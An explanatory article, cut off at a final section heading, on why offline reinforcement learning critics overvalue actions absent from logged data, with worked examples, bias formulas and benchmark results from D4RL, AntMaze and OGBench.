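# How offline reinforcement learning critics extrapolate beyond logged data, and how asymmetric value losses trade improvement against closeness to the logged policy

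## Learning values from logged data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and learns to make sequences of decisions that maximize its total reward. The agent usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead gets a fixed record of decisions made by other people or programs, and must find a better way of acting from that record alone. Robotics, driving and medicine are the usual candidates, because records are plentiful there and experiments are expensive or dangerous.

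If an offline agent overestimates the value of an action that never appears in the logged data, it cannot try the action and correct its estimate. Copying the logged policy avoids this problem but also rules out improving on that policy. Much of the research in the field looks for a balance between copying the policy and trusting the agent's own value estimates, and one family of methods adjusts this balance with a single parameter.

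### States, actions and values

At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′, which depends only on s and a, possibly with some randomness. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of all future rewards. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step from now and about 3.5 if it arrives in ten.

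Two functions turn this into something a program can learn. Q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following a certain policy from then on. V(s) is one number for the whole state. In the textbook definition it is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions that the policy would choose, though other summaries are possible, and the choice of summary matters a great deal later on. The two functions fit together through the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

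Q(s,a) = average of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

A table could hold these numbers for a small problem, but it soon becomes too large. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot with five actions and six state variables, each cut coarsely into 20 bins, which already needs a table of 320 million entries. So in practice Q is a neural network that estimates values for situations absent from its training data. This makes learning possible at scale, but it also leads to the problem with actions missing from the data.

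### The log, and how to copy it

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) describes the offline problem as learning from a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy or logged policy and is usually written μ. The learner rarely knows μ and sees only the actions that μ chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares this to ordinary empirical work in the social sciences, where the analyst has a dataset and cannot run a new experiment.

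Real logs often mix several decision-makers, whom a single policy μ can represent up to a point. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) restates a classic result that, for any mixture of policies that react only to the current state, there is a single such policy that visits each state as often as the mixture does. Its action probabilities in each state are the average of the individual policies' probabilities, weighted by how likely each decision-maker was to be the one in that state. However, this single policy can move from one state to another even when no logged trajectory contains both.

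Behaviour cloning estimates μ and then acts on it. It trains a policy π by supervised learning, with states as inputs and logged actions as labels, to maximise the average log π(a|s) over the dataset. It does not use rewards. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which cites Pomerleau (1991) for the method, cloning is sensitive to compounding errors because one wrong action leads to an unfamiliar state, where the next action is likely to be worse.

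Even a perfect clone of the logged policy repeats its mistakes and earns only the same return. Filtering the data helps, and one common variant clones only the tenth of trajectories with the highest return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) reports that this raised the score for a simulated hopping robot from 18.1 to 75.9, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. But a filter on whole trajectories cannot pick a good decision out of a bad trajectory. To do that, the learner needs to estimate the value of each action.

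### Two training targets

The critic is the learned function Q(s,a) that supplies this estimate. It is trained by regression. For every logged transition, the algorithm computes a target and moves Q(s,a) towards it, usually by reducing the squared difference. The Bellman equation gives the target as the logged reward plus γ times a value for the next state, s′. That value also comes from the critic, so the critic is trained partly on its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. The target therefore depends on which action in s′ the algorithm uses to compute that value.

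SARSA (the letters stand for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the action a′ that the log shows in the next state:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Minimizing squared error moves a prediction towards the mean of its targets, so after enough training the critic averages over the choices of the logged policy μ and estimates that policy's value. Training never requires a value for an action that isn't in the log.

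Q-learning uses the highest value that the critic gives to any action in the next state:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

This critic estimates the value of acting as well as possible from the next step on, whatever μ did there, which is far more useful when μ is mediocre. But the maximum is taken over all actions, including those missing from the data. Kostrikov and colleagues note that errors in the values of these missing actions often raise the target, because the maximum selects overestimates.

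Both targets reduce to r alone when the task ends at s′, because there is no future reward. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) stress in *Minari* that a recording that merely ran out of time is a different case, and that treating it as a true ending biases the values. If one network provides both the prediction and the target, each update also moves the target, so practitioners compute targets with a slower copy of the critic, called the target network. Kostrikov and colleagues move theirs 0.5% of the way toward the current critic at each step. The slower copy steadies training but has no bearing on whether the value of a particular action is right.

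The maximum is easy to compute over five buttons but hard over a robot's joint torques, where each target would require a search through a continuous space. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the actor, to output an action that the critic scores highly. The actor is the policy, and in these algorithms its action also replaces the maximum in the target. Offline, an unconstrained actor behaves much like Q-learning, moving towards the actions the critic scores highest, whether or not they appear in the logged data.

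### One state, four actions

A single state is enough to show how far apart the targets can be. The log contains three actions for that state; a fourth, D, was available but never logged.

| Action | Share of the log | True value | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| D | 0% | 2 | 14 |

The critic was trained on data for A, B and C, and we assume for simplicity that its values for them are exact. It had no data for D, so its value of 14 for D is extrapolated.

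The SARSA average is 0.55 × 0 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.1, the best logged value is 10, and the Q-learning maximum is 14. If an earlier action leads to this state with no reward and γ = 0.9, that action is worth 9 to an agent that then takes the best logged action. The SARSA estimate is 1.89 on average, and the Q-learning estimate is 12.6. Bootstrapping passes either error back to earlier states.

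A policy that picks the action with the critic's highest value chooses D and gets 2. A clone that reproduces the logged proportions gets 2.1, so training the critic gave a slightly worse result than copying the log. Choosing C would have given 10, and the log contained enough information to work that out.

Choosing D and choosing C more often carry different risks. Choosing D requires extrapolation, because it relies on the critic's value for an action that the data do not cover. Choosing C more than 5% of the time departs from the logged policy but requires no extrapolation. For example, a policy that takes A 10% of the time, B 40% and C 50% has an expected value of 6.6, three times the logged average, and uses only actions with recorded outcomes. An algorithm could also extrapolate while staying close to the logged policy. If it trained its critic with the Q-learning target and then deployed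 a clone of μ, the deployed policy would stay close to μ, but the critic's values would still contain the 14.

Kostrikov and colleagues build on this distinction by training a critic only on state-action pairs from the dataset, which they call in-sample learning. They aim for a target near the best logged value, 10 in the example, without ever evaluating the critic at an action like D. An asymmetric loss makes this possible by penalising errors in one direction more than in the other.

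Real data complicates this example in two ways. An action with a 5% share appears about once in twenty visits, so an estimate of C's value would rest on little evidence, and its 10 might be luck. In continuous problems, the log also seldom contains exactly the same state twice, so "55% of the time" refers to similar states, and whether an action counts as logged becomes a matter of degree.

### What the benchmarks test

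Most of the evidence on these methods comes from D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks and datasets released by Fu and colleagues. In its locomotion tasks, a policy must move one of three simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d) forward. The "medium" datasets hold a million steps from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" holds all the data collected while training that policy to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes mediocre and expert data in equal parts. These tasks test whether a method can improve on mediocre or uneven behaviour. As Kostrikov and colleagues point out, many of the trajectories are already close to optimal, so putting more weight on good data helps a lot.

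In the harder AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot with eight joints has to cross a small, medium or large maze, and it receives a reward of 1 only on reaching the goal. Most logged trajectories run between other places, chosen at random in the "diverse" datasets and by hand in the "play" datasets. Few or no logged trajectories in the medium and large mazes run efficiently from the test start to the test goal, but one may lead from the start to a junction and another from that junction to the goal. Fu and colleagues call combining the two stitching. A planner chose the waypoints and a trained controller walked between them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) says this gives the data narrow coverage. Many actions are therefore missing from the data, and the critic can be wrong about their values.

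Kostrikov and colleagues compared their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), with a one-step method that trains a SARSA-style critic and improves on the logged policy once. Total scores over nine locomotion datasets were nearly equal, at 692.4 for IQL and 684.6 for the one-step method. On the four medium and large mazes, IQL scored between 39.6 and 71.2, while the one-step method never scored above 0.3 and plain behavior cloning scored zero on all four.

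SARSA also bootstraps, so it too carries value across the junction. Ghugare and colleagues explain that both SARSA and Q-learning can connect states that never share a trajectory, but only Q-learning can evaluate policies other than the logged one and improve on them repeatedly. SARSA averages the log's wrong turns into its values at every step. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small U-shaped maze, where the log has one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The SARSA values fall almost to zero a short way from the goal, and the resulting policy is poor.

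How much AntMaze depends on joining trajectories is less settled than the scores suggest. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs in the D4RL maze tests already occur in the training data, so success does not strictly require connecting separate trajectories. The old scores do show the need to select good moves from poor data over a long distance. Younis and colleagues regenerated the datasets on maintained software in 2026, and on their version of AntMaze plain cloning averages 47.0 and IQL 48.6. Those are best-checkpoint scores, which overstate every method's performance, but the once very large gap between the two methods has nearly closed, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

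In high-dimensional problems, however, trajectories almost never cross exactly, so to stitch them together the critic has to treat nearby states as alike. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) found that critics trained on actual returns, without bootstrapping, can also stitch, and that enlarging the network mattered more than whether the targets were bootstrapped. The agents in that study collected their own data in a box-moving game, so the result applies to fixed logs only by analogy.

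*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tests stitching more directly. Its 85 datasets cover mazes, robot manipulation and drawing, and were originally meant for agents that must reach any goal they are given. The maze datasets include "navigate" data from a noisy expert, "explore" data from near-random wandering, and "stitch" data made of short pieces, up to eight of which the agent may have to join. In the large ant maze, a goal-reaching version of IQL succeeded 34% of the time with the navigate data and 7% with the stitch data. The benchmark also has single-task versions with a fixed goal and ordinary rewards, which have become a common test for standard offline methods. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses 50 such tasks from ten environments as its standard set.

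## Why a critic overvalues actions missing from the data

The critic's inflated value of 14 for action D matters mainly because bootstrapping carries the error into the values of actions that the data cover well, and the error can grow as it spreads. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named this problem extrapolation error, in which state-action pairs missing from the data get unrealistic values because the trained policy and the dataset favour different actions. *SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimation as the main thing that offline methods try to overcome.

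### One error, followed through training

Call the state with the four actions s′, and the state before it s, where a logged action a led to s′ without a reward. Training repeats these steps:

1. The regression adjusts the network until its outputs match the targets for the logged pairs. In s′ these are A, B and C. No term in the loss involves D.
2. The network still outputs a number for D, as it does for any input. That number is a by-product of fitting the other pairs, and here it is 14.
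3. The maximum picks out this number, so the target for the logged pair (s, a) is 12.6 instead of 9. The network fits this pair well, but it fits it to a wrong target.
4. To raise Q(s, a), the optimiser changes weights that also affect the output for D. If Q(s′, D) rises to 15 as a result, the next target is 13.5.

The last step could also lower the value of D, which would shrink the error. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) gives a small problem in which the error never shrinks. The only reward is 1, for taking action a₀ in the starting state s₁, which ends the episode. Action a₁ leads from s₁ to s₂, and action a₂ leads from s₂ to s₃. The dataset holds these three transitions and none that begin in s₃. The network gives every action in s₂ the value w, an adjustable weight, and every action in s₃ the value βw, where β is a fixed number larger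 than 1/γ.

Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1.2, and w starts at 0.1. The target for the logged step from s₂ to s₃ is 0.9 × 1.2w, or 1.08w. Training raises w to meet this target, but that also raises the value of s₃ and therefore the target. If each round of training fits its target fully, w grows by 8% a round. After 32 rounds, the value of a₁ in the starting state, which is 0.9w, has passed 1, the value of a₀. The greedy policy then takes the path with no reward, even though the log contains the optimal action and the critic has learned its value correctly. w keeps growing without limit. Momentum or a different optimiser doesn't help, because neither changes the sign of the update.

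Gulcehre and colleagues prove that this can happen but make no claim about how often it does. In their example, the maximum contributes almost nothing to the divergence because all actions in s₃ have the same value. Divergence needs only a target computed from a state-action pair without data, and weights that link that pair's value to a logged pair's. A SARSA critic would not diverge here, because the log contains no action in s₃ from which to compute a target.

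### Why an online agent can recover

An agent that can act in its environment can correct an overestimate. If its critic gives D a value of 14, the policy takes D, receives 2, and adds that transition to the data. The next updates pull Q(s′, D) down, and the maximum returns to 10. Fujimoto and colleagues add that overestimation may help such an agent, because it leads the policy to try unfamiliar actions. The correction works as long as the policy that collects data stays close to the policy in training. Offline, the dataset never changes, so a policy can prefer D for a million updates without ever trying it.

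Learning online does not fully correct overestimation, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared predicted and actual returns for DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep network, on six Atari games. Although DQN played the games as it learned, its predictions still ended consistently above the returns its policies earned. In the two games with the most extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began. The paper distinguishes this from deliberate optimism, in which an algorithm gives a bonus to actions it knows little about, because Q-learning's overestimates appear after updates, in values that look settled.

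### Errors that average to zero still push values up

A network's output for an unseen action could as easily be too low as too high, but the maximum selects the overestimates. If the critic had given action D a value of −10, the maximum would have been 10 and the mistake would have done no harm.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of this effect, which is now known as maximisation bias. Suppose that n actions have the same true value and that the critic's errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The average error is zero, but the maximum is too high by an average of

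ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

and the target, which discounts the next state's value, is too high by γ times that. For ten actions and ε = 1 the maximum is 0.82 too high.

If the errors are normally distributed, the bias grows without limit as the number of actions increases. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 5, and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A University of Washington table puts the expected largest of ten such draws at about 1.54, so the highest estimate averages about 6.54. For 100 actions, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an expected gap of 5.015 between the largest and smallest draws. By symmetry, the expected largest draw is half of that, about 2.51. The bias grows slowly after that. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 3.04 for 500 draws.

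These figures are for the worst case, in which all the actions are equally good. The bias disappears if the gap in value between the best action and the others is too large for the errors to close. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more overestimation in navigation than in board games, because many moves across open ground are about equally good, while a game position often has only a few good moves.

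Overestimation doesn't require the errors to be random or independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if m actions share one true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With two actions and errors of +1 and −1, the bound and the actual overestimate are both 1. The bound shrinks as actions are added, but the typical bias grows.

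"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" demonstrates this overestimation in a setting close to the offline problem. It takes ten actions with identical true values and fits a polynomial to each action's exact values at a slightly different set of states. Even without noise, the maximum of the ten curves lies above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial that passes through every sample is less accurate between samples than a stiffer one that misses some, and it leads to worse overestimation. Fitting the logged data perfectly therefore does not prevent a critic from overestimating values.

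Robots with continuous actions have no list of actions to maximise over, but training an actor to maximise the critic's score produces the same bias. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) compared the policies produced by two small updates, the first following the critic's gradient and the second following the true value's gradient. The critic scores the first policy at least as high as the second, but the second is actually at least as good. So unless the critic undervalues the second policy, it must overvalue the first. In offline training, following the critic's gradient leads to actions outside the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that the highest-scoring actions were almost always at the limits of what the robot could do.

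### How a small bias becomes a large one

Suppose the maximum adds an excess of ε in every state, on top of any error already in the critic's values. If those values are b too high, the target for the preceding pair is γ(b + ε) too high. Training settles when the two biases are equal:

b = γ(b + ε), which gives b = γε / (1 − γ)

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bias is 0.099 / 0.01 = 9.9, or 99 times the excess that a single backup adds. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.9. Long-horizon tasks need a discount factor near 1, so this bias affects them most.

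A bias of 9.9 on every value would leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but in practice the bias varies from state to state, and Thrun and Schwartz showed how that can reverse the ranking. On a path to a goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival, action values should fall with distance from the goal, from 1 for the last step to 0.99 for the one before it and 0.98 for the one before that. With an excess of 0.1 per backup, they become 1, then 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.09, then 1.18, and they climb towards 9.9 as the distance grows. A greedy agent would then prefer to stay away from the goal. For an excess of c, the reversal happens whenever γ is above 1/(1 + c), which is about 0.91 for c = 0.1.

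Even one overestimate at the start of an otherwise correct path can be enough to make learning fail. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that errors must stay below about 0.0094 for a 60-step path with five actions per state and a reward of 1 at the goal. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle. Learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, even with their best function approximator. With a weaker one, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1.

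Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, state the compounding in a general form. Let Q* be the true value of acting optimally, and let ζₖ(s,a) be the distance between the critic and Q* after round k of training. Let δₖ(s,a) be the distance between the critic and the target it should have matched in that round. Then

ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ max over a′ of E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′) ]

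where E is the average over next states. (Where outcomes are random, the maximum should strictly be taken inside the average. With one outcome per action the order makes no difference.) The inequality holds because the critic can be wrong in two ways: it can miss its target, or the target can be wrong, and the target is wrong by at most γ times the worst error at the next state. If every δ were at most 0.1, repeated use of the inequality would limit the total error to 0.1 / (1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.99.

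Offline training provides no such limit on δ. It reduces δ only on logged pairs, so Kumar and colleagues expect δ to be large elsewhere, and the maximum over a′ covers every action, logged or not. A single unlogged pair with a large error loosens the bound on every logged pair that leads to it. The inequality gives only an upper limit, and the actual error may be far smaller.

Errors also compound when the Bellman update has no maximum, but they do less harm. In their 2018 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues unrolled the Bellman equation for a fixed policy and found that the critic's value equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of future fitting errors. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in this sum. Maximisation removes the cancellation by favouring actions whose values are overestimated.

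### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three causes, which need different remedies.

If the log has nothing similar to the pair (s′, a′), as with action D, the critic's value for it can be arbitrarily wrong. This problem arises only when the critic generalises. Tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset provably finds the best policy for an altered problem in which each unlogged action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the table starts at zero, D's value stays at zero. A neural network has no such default, because training on logged actions also changes its values for unlogged ones.

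Older methods that average over similar data can also overvalue actions missing from the log. In one example with two states and two actions, the log shows the optimal behaviour: a₁ in the first state, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second, then a₀, which gives no reward and leads back. Each action appears once, so a method that estimates an action's value from that action's own examples gives it the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, these values are 5.26 for a₁ and 4.74 for a₀. They are correct for the logged state-action pairs, but the resulting policy picks a₁ in both states, even though it is useless in the second.

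**Model bias** occurs when outcomes are random and a few logged transitions misrepresent their probabilities. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 half the time and −10 otherwise, and the log contains it once, with a reward of 10. The critic learns a value of 10, but the true average is 0. Because this state-action pair is in the data, even a method that never evaluates unlogged actions can make this error. In an environment without randomness, one transition per pair is enough to prevent it.

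The loss weights each state-action pair by how often it appears in the log. In the four-action example, A appears eleven times as often as C, so an error on A adds eleven times as much to the loss as an equal error on C. A network with limited capacity will fit A better. If the new policy takes C half the time, its value depends on the estimate that got the least weight in training. Reweighting the loss towards the new policy helps only when the log contains the pairs that policy would produce.

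### Two agents trained on the same data

The same paper tested how much this matters in practice by training DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on three fixed datasets from the simulated Hopper robot. The offline agent never interacted with the environment during training.

The first dataset, called the final buffer, contains everything an ordinary online DDPG agent experienced during a million training steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions. This was meant to give broad coverage. The imitation dataset contains a million transitions recorded by a fully trained agent acting as the expert.

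In the concurrent experiment, which is the most informative, two DDPG agents trained side by side for a million steps. One agent chose the actions, with a little noise, and both learned from a shared buffer containing every transition. The agents used the same algorithm and data but differed in their initial policies and in which of them was acting.

The offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that collected the data in all three experiments. In the concurrent experiment, the gap was large in every trial, and the offline agent's value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. The data cannot have been too poor to learn from, since the acting agent learned from them. Most likely, the acting agent did better because it could correct its overestimates, as described earlier. When it overvalued an action, it took that action, and the result went into the buffer. If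 the offline agent overvalued a different action, the buffer might never include that action's result.

Even with the broad coverage of the final buffer, the values were highly unstable and performance suffered. On the expert data, the agent soon began to take actions the expert never took, its values diverged, and it failed to learn. Behaviour cloning did best of all the methods on that dataset. The results were similar on other simulated robots. These experiments do not separate the three causes, but because the final buffer was so varied, training mismatch may explain more of the failure there than absent data does.

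### More data of the same kind

A model that does well on its training data but badly elsewhere usually improves with more data. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training soft actor-critic (SAC) on different numbers of expert transitions from the simulated HalfCheetah. The returns were negative while the critic's values were so large that the paper plots their logarithm, and adding data did not fix this. More expert transitions cover more states in which the expert acted well, but they don't record what happens after a bad action, so training on them doesn't lower the critic's values for bad actions.

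The variety of actions in a dataset appears to matter more than its size. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained several algorithms on nine Atari games, each with 10 million transitions from a single partially trained agent. The best of DQN and two related algorithms generally scored below even the noisy policy that had collected the data, and drops in score coincided with diverging value estimates. Earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues had found that the same kinds of algorithm could do well offline, but on 50 million transitions from an agent's whole training history, which included the actions of many different policies, some of them bad.

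Gulcehre and colleagues tested the effect of varied actions more directly in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. They recorded one dataset from an expert agent and another from the same agent with a quarter of its actions replaced by random ones. Behaviour cloning did much worse on the noisy data, while the value-based methods, including plain offline Q-learning, did as well or better. The noisy dataset was better for these methods because it included the outcomes of alternatives to the expert's actions.

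### Double critics and ensembles

The maximum uses the same estimates to choose an action and to value it, so an error that gets an action chosen also inflates its value. Double Q-learning uses one critic to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, choosing the action with the first critic does not bias the second critic's estimate upward. In the Atari tests by van Hasselt and colleagues, a version that used the target network as the second critic brought predictions much closer to the actual returns, and scores improved on several games.

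For actor-critic methods this version did little, because the policy changes slowly and the target network is nearly a copy of the critic. The 2018 paper by Fujimoto and colleagues therefore trained two critics and used the lower value, which they call clipped double Q-learning:

target = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ), with a′ from the actor

If a second critic gave D a value of 6, the minimum would be 6, and C, at 10, would again be the best action. If it gave D 12, D would still win. Taking the minimum can make values too low, but *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) argued that this is the lesser problem, because a policy avoids undervalued actions and so doesn't pass their errors on. However, *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) showed, in a simple model with approximation errors, that both double and clipped double Q-learning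 have several approximate fixed points, so training can settle on the wrong values.

Double DQN was not designed for missing data, and Gulcehre and colleagues found that it still overestimated severely offline. On Atari datasets of different sizes, its overestimation grew as the data shrank. A SARSA-style critic overestimated far less at every size. The two methods scored about the same on the full datasets, but the SARSA-style critic scored higher as the data shrank. This suggests that most of the offline error comes from extrapolation, and two critics trained on the same data can share that error.

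SAC-N takes the minimum over N critics. If their values for an action are normally distributed around a mean with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum lies below the mean by 0.56σ for two critics, 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for 100. The penalty is small where the critics agree and large where they don't, and they should disagree most on actions the data do not cover. *UNIQ* (2026) gives the multiple of σ as roughly √(2 log N), but DasGupta and colleagues advise against this approximation, which for 500 draws gives 3.53 instead of 3.04. By either figure, the penalty grows slowly with N, and going from ten critics to 500 only about doubles it, from 1.54σ to 3.04σ.

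*Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reports that SAC-N beat earlier methods on the D4RL benchmark by a wide margin but needed up to 500 critics on some datasets. EDAC, proposed alongside SAC-N, adds a term to the loss that makes the critics differ more from one another. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports that this cut the number of critics by up to 90%. *UNIQ* cites later work in which a carefully tuned method with two critics matched or exceeded EDAC, so such scores don't require a large ensemble.

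An ensemble still evaluates unlogged actions, and it protects the policy only if the critics disagree where they are wrong. In the 2019 Hopper paper, Fujimoto and colleagues tested this by training ensembles of four and ten critics on the expert data, along with a policy whose only goal was to choose actions on which the critics agreed. If disagreement were a perfect measure of missing data, this policy would have copied the expert. The ensembles kept the values stable, and ten critics measured uncertainty better than four, but neither ensemble kept the policy to the expert's actions.

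## How far a neural critic can be trusted beyond logged actions

The four-action example gave the unlogged action D an arbitrary value of 14. In a short list of unrelated actions, such errors have little pattern. With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, an unlogged action can lie close to logged ones or far from them. A neural critic's errors tend to be small near the data and can grow steadily in directions that the data do not cover.

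### Between the logged actions and outside them

The convex hull of a set of actions contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. If a log of car journeys contains throttle settings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the hull is the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.6. For actions with two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the logged points. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, call it interpolation when a critic values an unlogged point inside the hull, and extrapolation when the point is outside it. They draw the hull around state-action pairs, not just actions.

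Their first test used an agent on a line from −10 to 10 that moves by up to 1 per step and gets more reward the closer it is to 10. They built several datasets of 200 transitions, each covering a different part of the space of states and actions. On each dataset they trained TD3, the actor-critic algorithm that introduced clipped double Q-learning, and compared the critic's values with true values from simulated returns. Errors were low inside the hull and just beyond its boundary, and higher further out. This pattern held across random seeds, though the details varied. The error measure subtracts the smallest error in each state, which removes any error shared by all actions. What remains is how unevenly the critic errs across actions, and this unevenness can change their ranking.

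In high dimensions, the hull of the logged actions may cover only a small part of the action space. If the logged actions of the eight-jointed AntMaze robot span 80% of each joint's range, their hull fills at most 0.8⁸, or 17%, of that space.

### A bound that grows with distance

Li and colleagues also derived a bound. Let x be a state-action pair outside the data, x₀ the nearest logged pair and d the distance between them. Then

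|Q(x) − Q(x₀)| ≤ C ( √(m·d) + 2d )

where m is the smaller of the lengths of the vectors x and x₀, and C is a constant that depends on the trained critic. With m = 1, the critic's value can differ from the nearest logged value by at most 0.12C at a distance of 0.01, by C at 0.25, and by 10C at 4.

The hull matters here only because a pair inside it can't be further from the data than the width of the dataset. But a pair outside the hull can be closer to the data than one inside it. If drivers only ever used throttle settings of 0.1 and 0.9, a setting of 0.5 is inside the hull and 0.4 from the nearest logged action. Full throttle is outside the hull but only 0.1 away, so the bound is tighter there.

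The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes a network with infinitely wide layers trained in infinitely small steps. Such a network behaves like a linear model, Q(x) = Φ(x)·β, with fixed features Φ and trained weights β. For a two-layer network, the features of two points at distance d differ by at most √(m·d) + 2d, and multiplying this limit by the size of β gives the bound. (The published proof uses the largest entry of β where the inequality needs its Euclidean length. Correcting this changes the constant C but not the shape of the bound.) The critics in the paper's experiments had three layers of 256 units, and the features of such networks can change during training. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the bound for actions near a logged action in the same state, and notes that the theory does not apply to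 some advanced architectures.

The proof also treats each round of training as a regression with fixed targets. C is finite in any one round, but the theorem does not limit its growth across rounds, so the bound does not rule out divergence.

The theorem compares two outputs of the same network, so it shows that the critic changes gradually, not that it is right. Suppose drivers always steer around an obstacle, some to the left and some to the right. Driving straight ahead lies inside the convex hull of their actions, so a smooth critic may give it a value similar to theirs, although it ends in a crash. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, extend the bound to a margin around the hull and describe the result as a safety guarantee. They then argue that the value of a nearby logged action is a suitable target for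 an unlogged one. This requires the true value function to be continuous, but the continuity assumption they state is about the network.

Li and colleagues tested the bound on critics trained on the medium datasets of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They created interpolated points by averaging logged pairs with random weights, and extrapolated points by using some negative weights or weights that did not sum to one. For each point, they measured the distance to the nearest logged pair and the difference between the critic's values for the two. The largest differences grew with distance, and they were smaller for interpolated points than for most extrapolated ones. The predicted pattern therefore appears in ordinary finite networks, at least on these three robots. Only the one-dimensional experiment checked the critic's values against true returns.

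Some indirect evidence suggests that a critic's values for actions near the data are accurate enough to be useful. The same team deleted about a tenth of the data in four AntMaze datasets, taking it from two small areas on the route to the goal. IQL, which trains its critic only on logged actions, lost between 86% and 98% of its score. A method that let its policy use unlogged actions near the data lost between 48% and 60%, although its scores varied widely between runs.

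### Straight lines outside the data

Most critics in this literature use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a function made of linear pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Far enough from the origin in any direction, no more units switch, so the output follows a straight line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that ReLU networks quickly become almost linear outside the training data. They proved that along any ray from the origin, the slope of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. This proof also assumes infinite width, but they then trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths and learning rates. Straight lines fitted to these networks' predictions outside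 the training range always explained more than 99% of the variation.

Suppose a critic's value rises from 1 at a throttle of 0.2 to 3 at 0.6, the highest logged setting. If the critic extrapolates linearly, it gives full throttle (1.0) a value of 5. The true value might be much lower if the car skids at full throttle, but no logged transition shows this.

The slope also depends on the direction. When Xu and colleagues trained networks on a linear function, they extrapolated well if the training data lay in every direction from the origin. They did much worse if one input never varied, or if some inputs were always positive or always negative. Logs often have such gaps. If every driver used the same gear, the data don't show how value changes with gear, yet the network still has some slope in that direction. Value functions are also rarely linear, and the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic,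 cosine and square-root functions even with data in every direction.

If the critic is linear in the action and each joint has a lower and an upper limit, the highest value lies at a corner of the action space, with every joint at one of its limits, because a straight line reaches its maximum at one end. The maximum can lie outside the logged data even if the critic doesn't slope upwards in every direction. For a robot with eight joints, a sufficiently strong rise towards any one of the 16 joint limits is enough.

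### How far the highest-scoring actions are from the data

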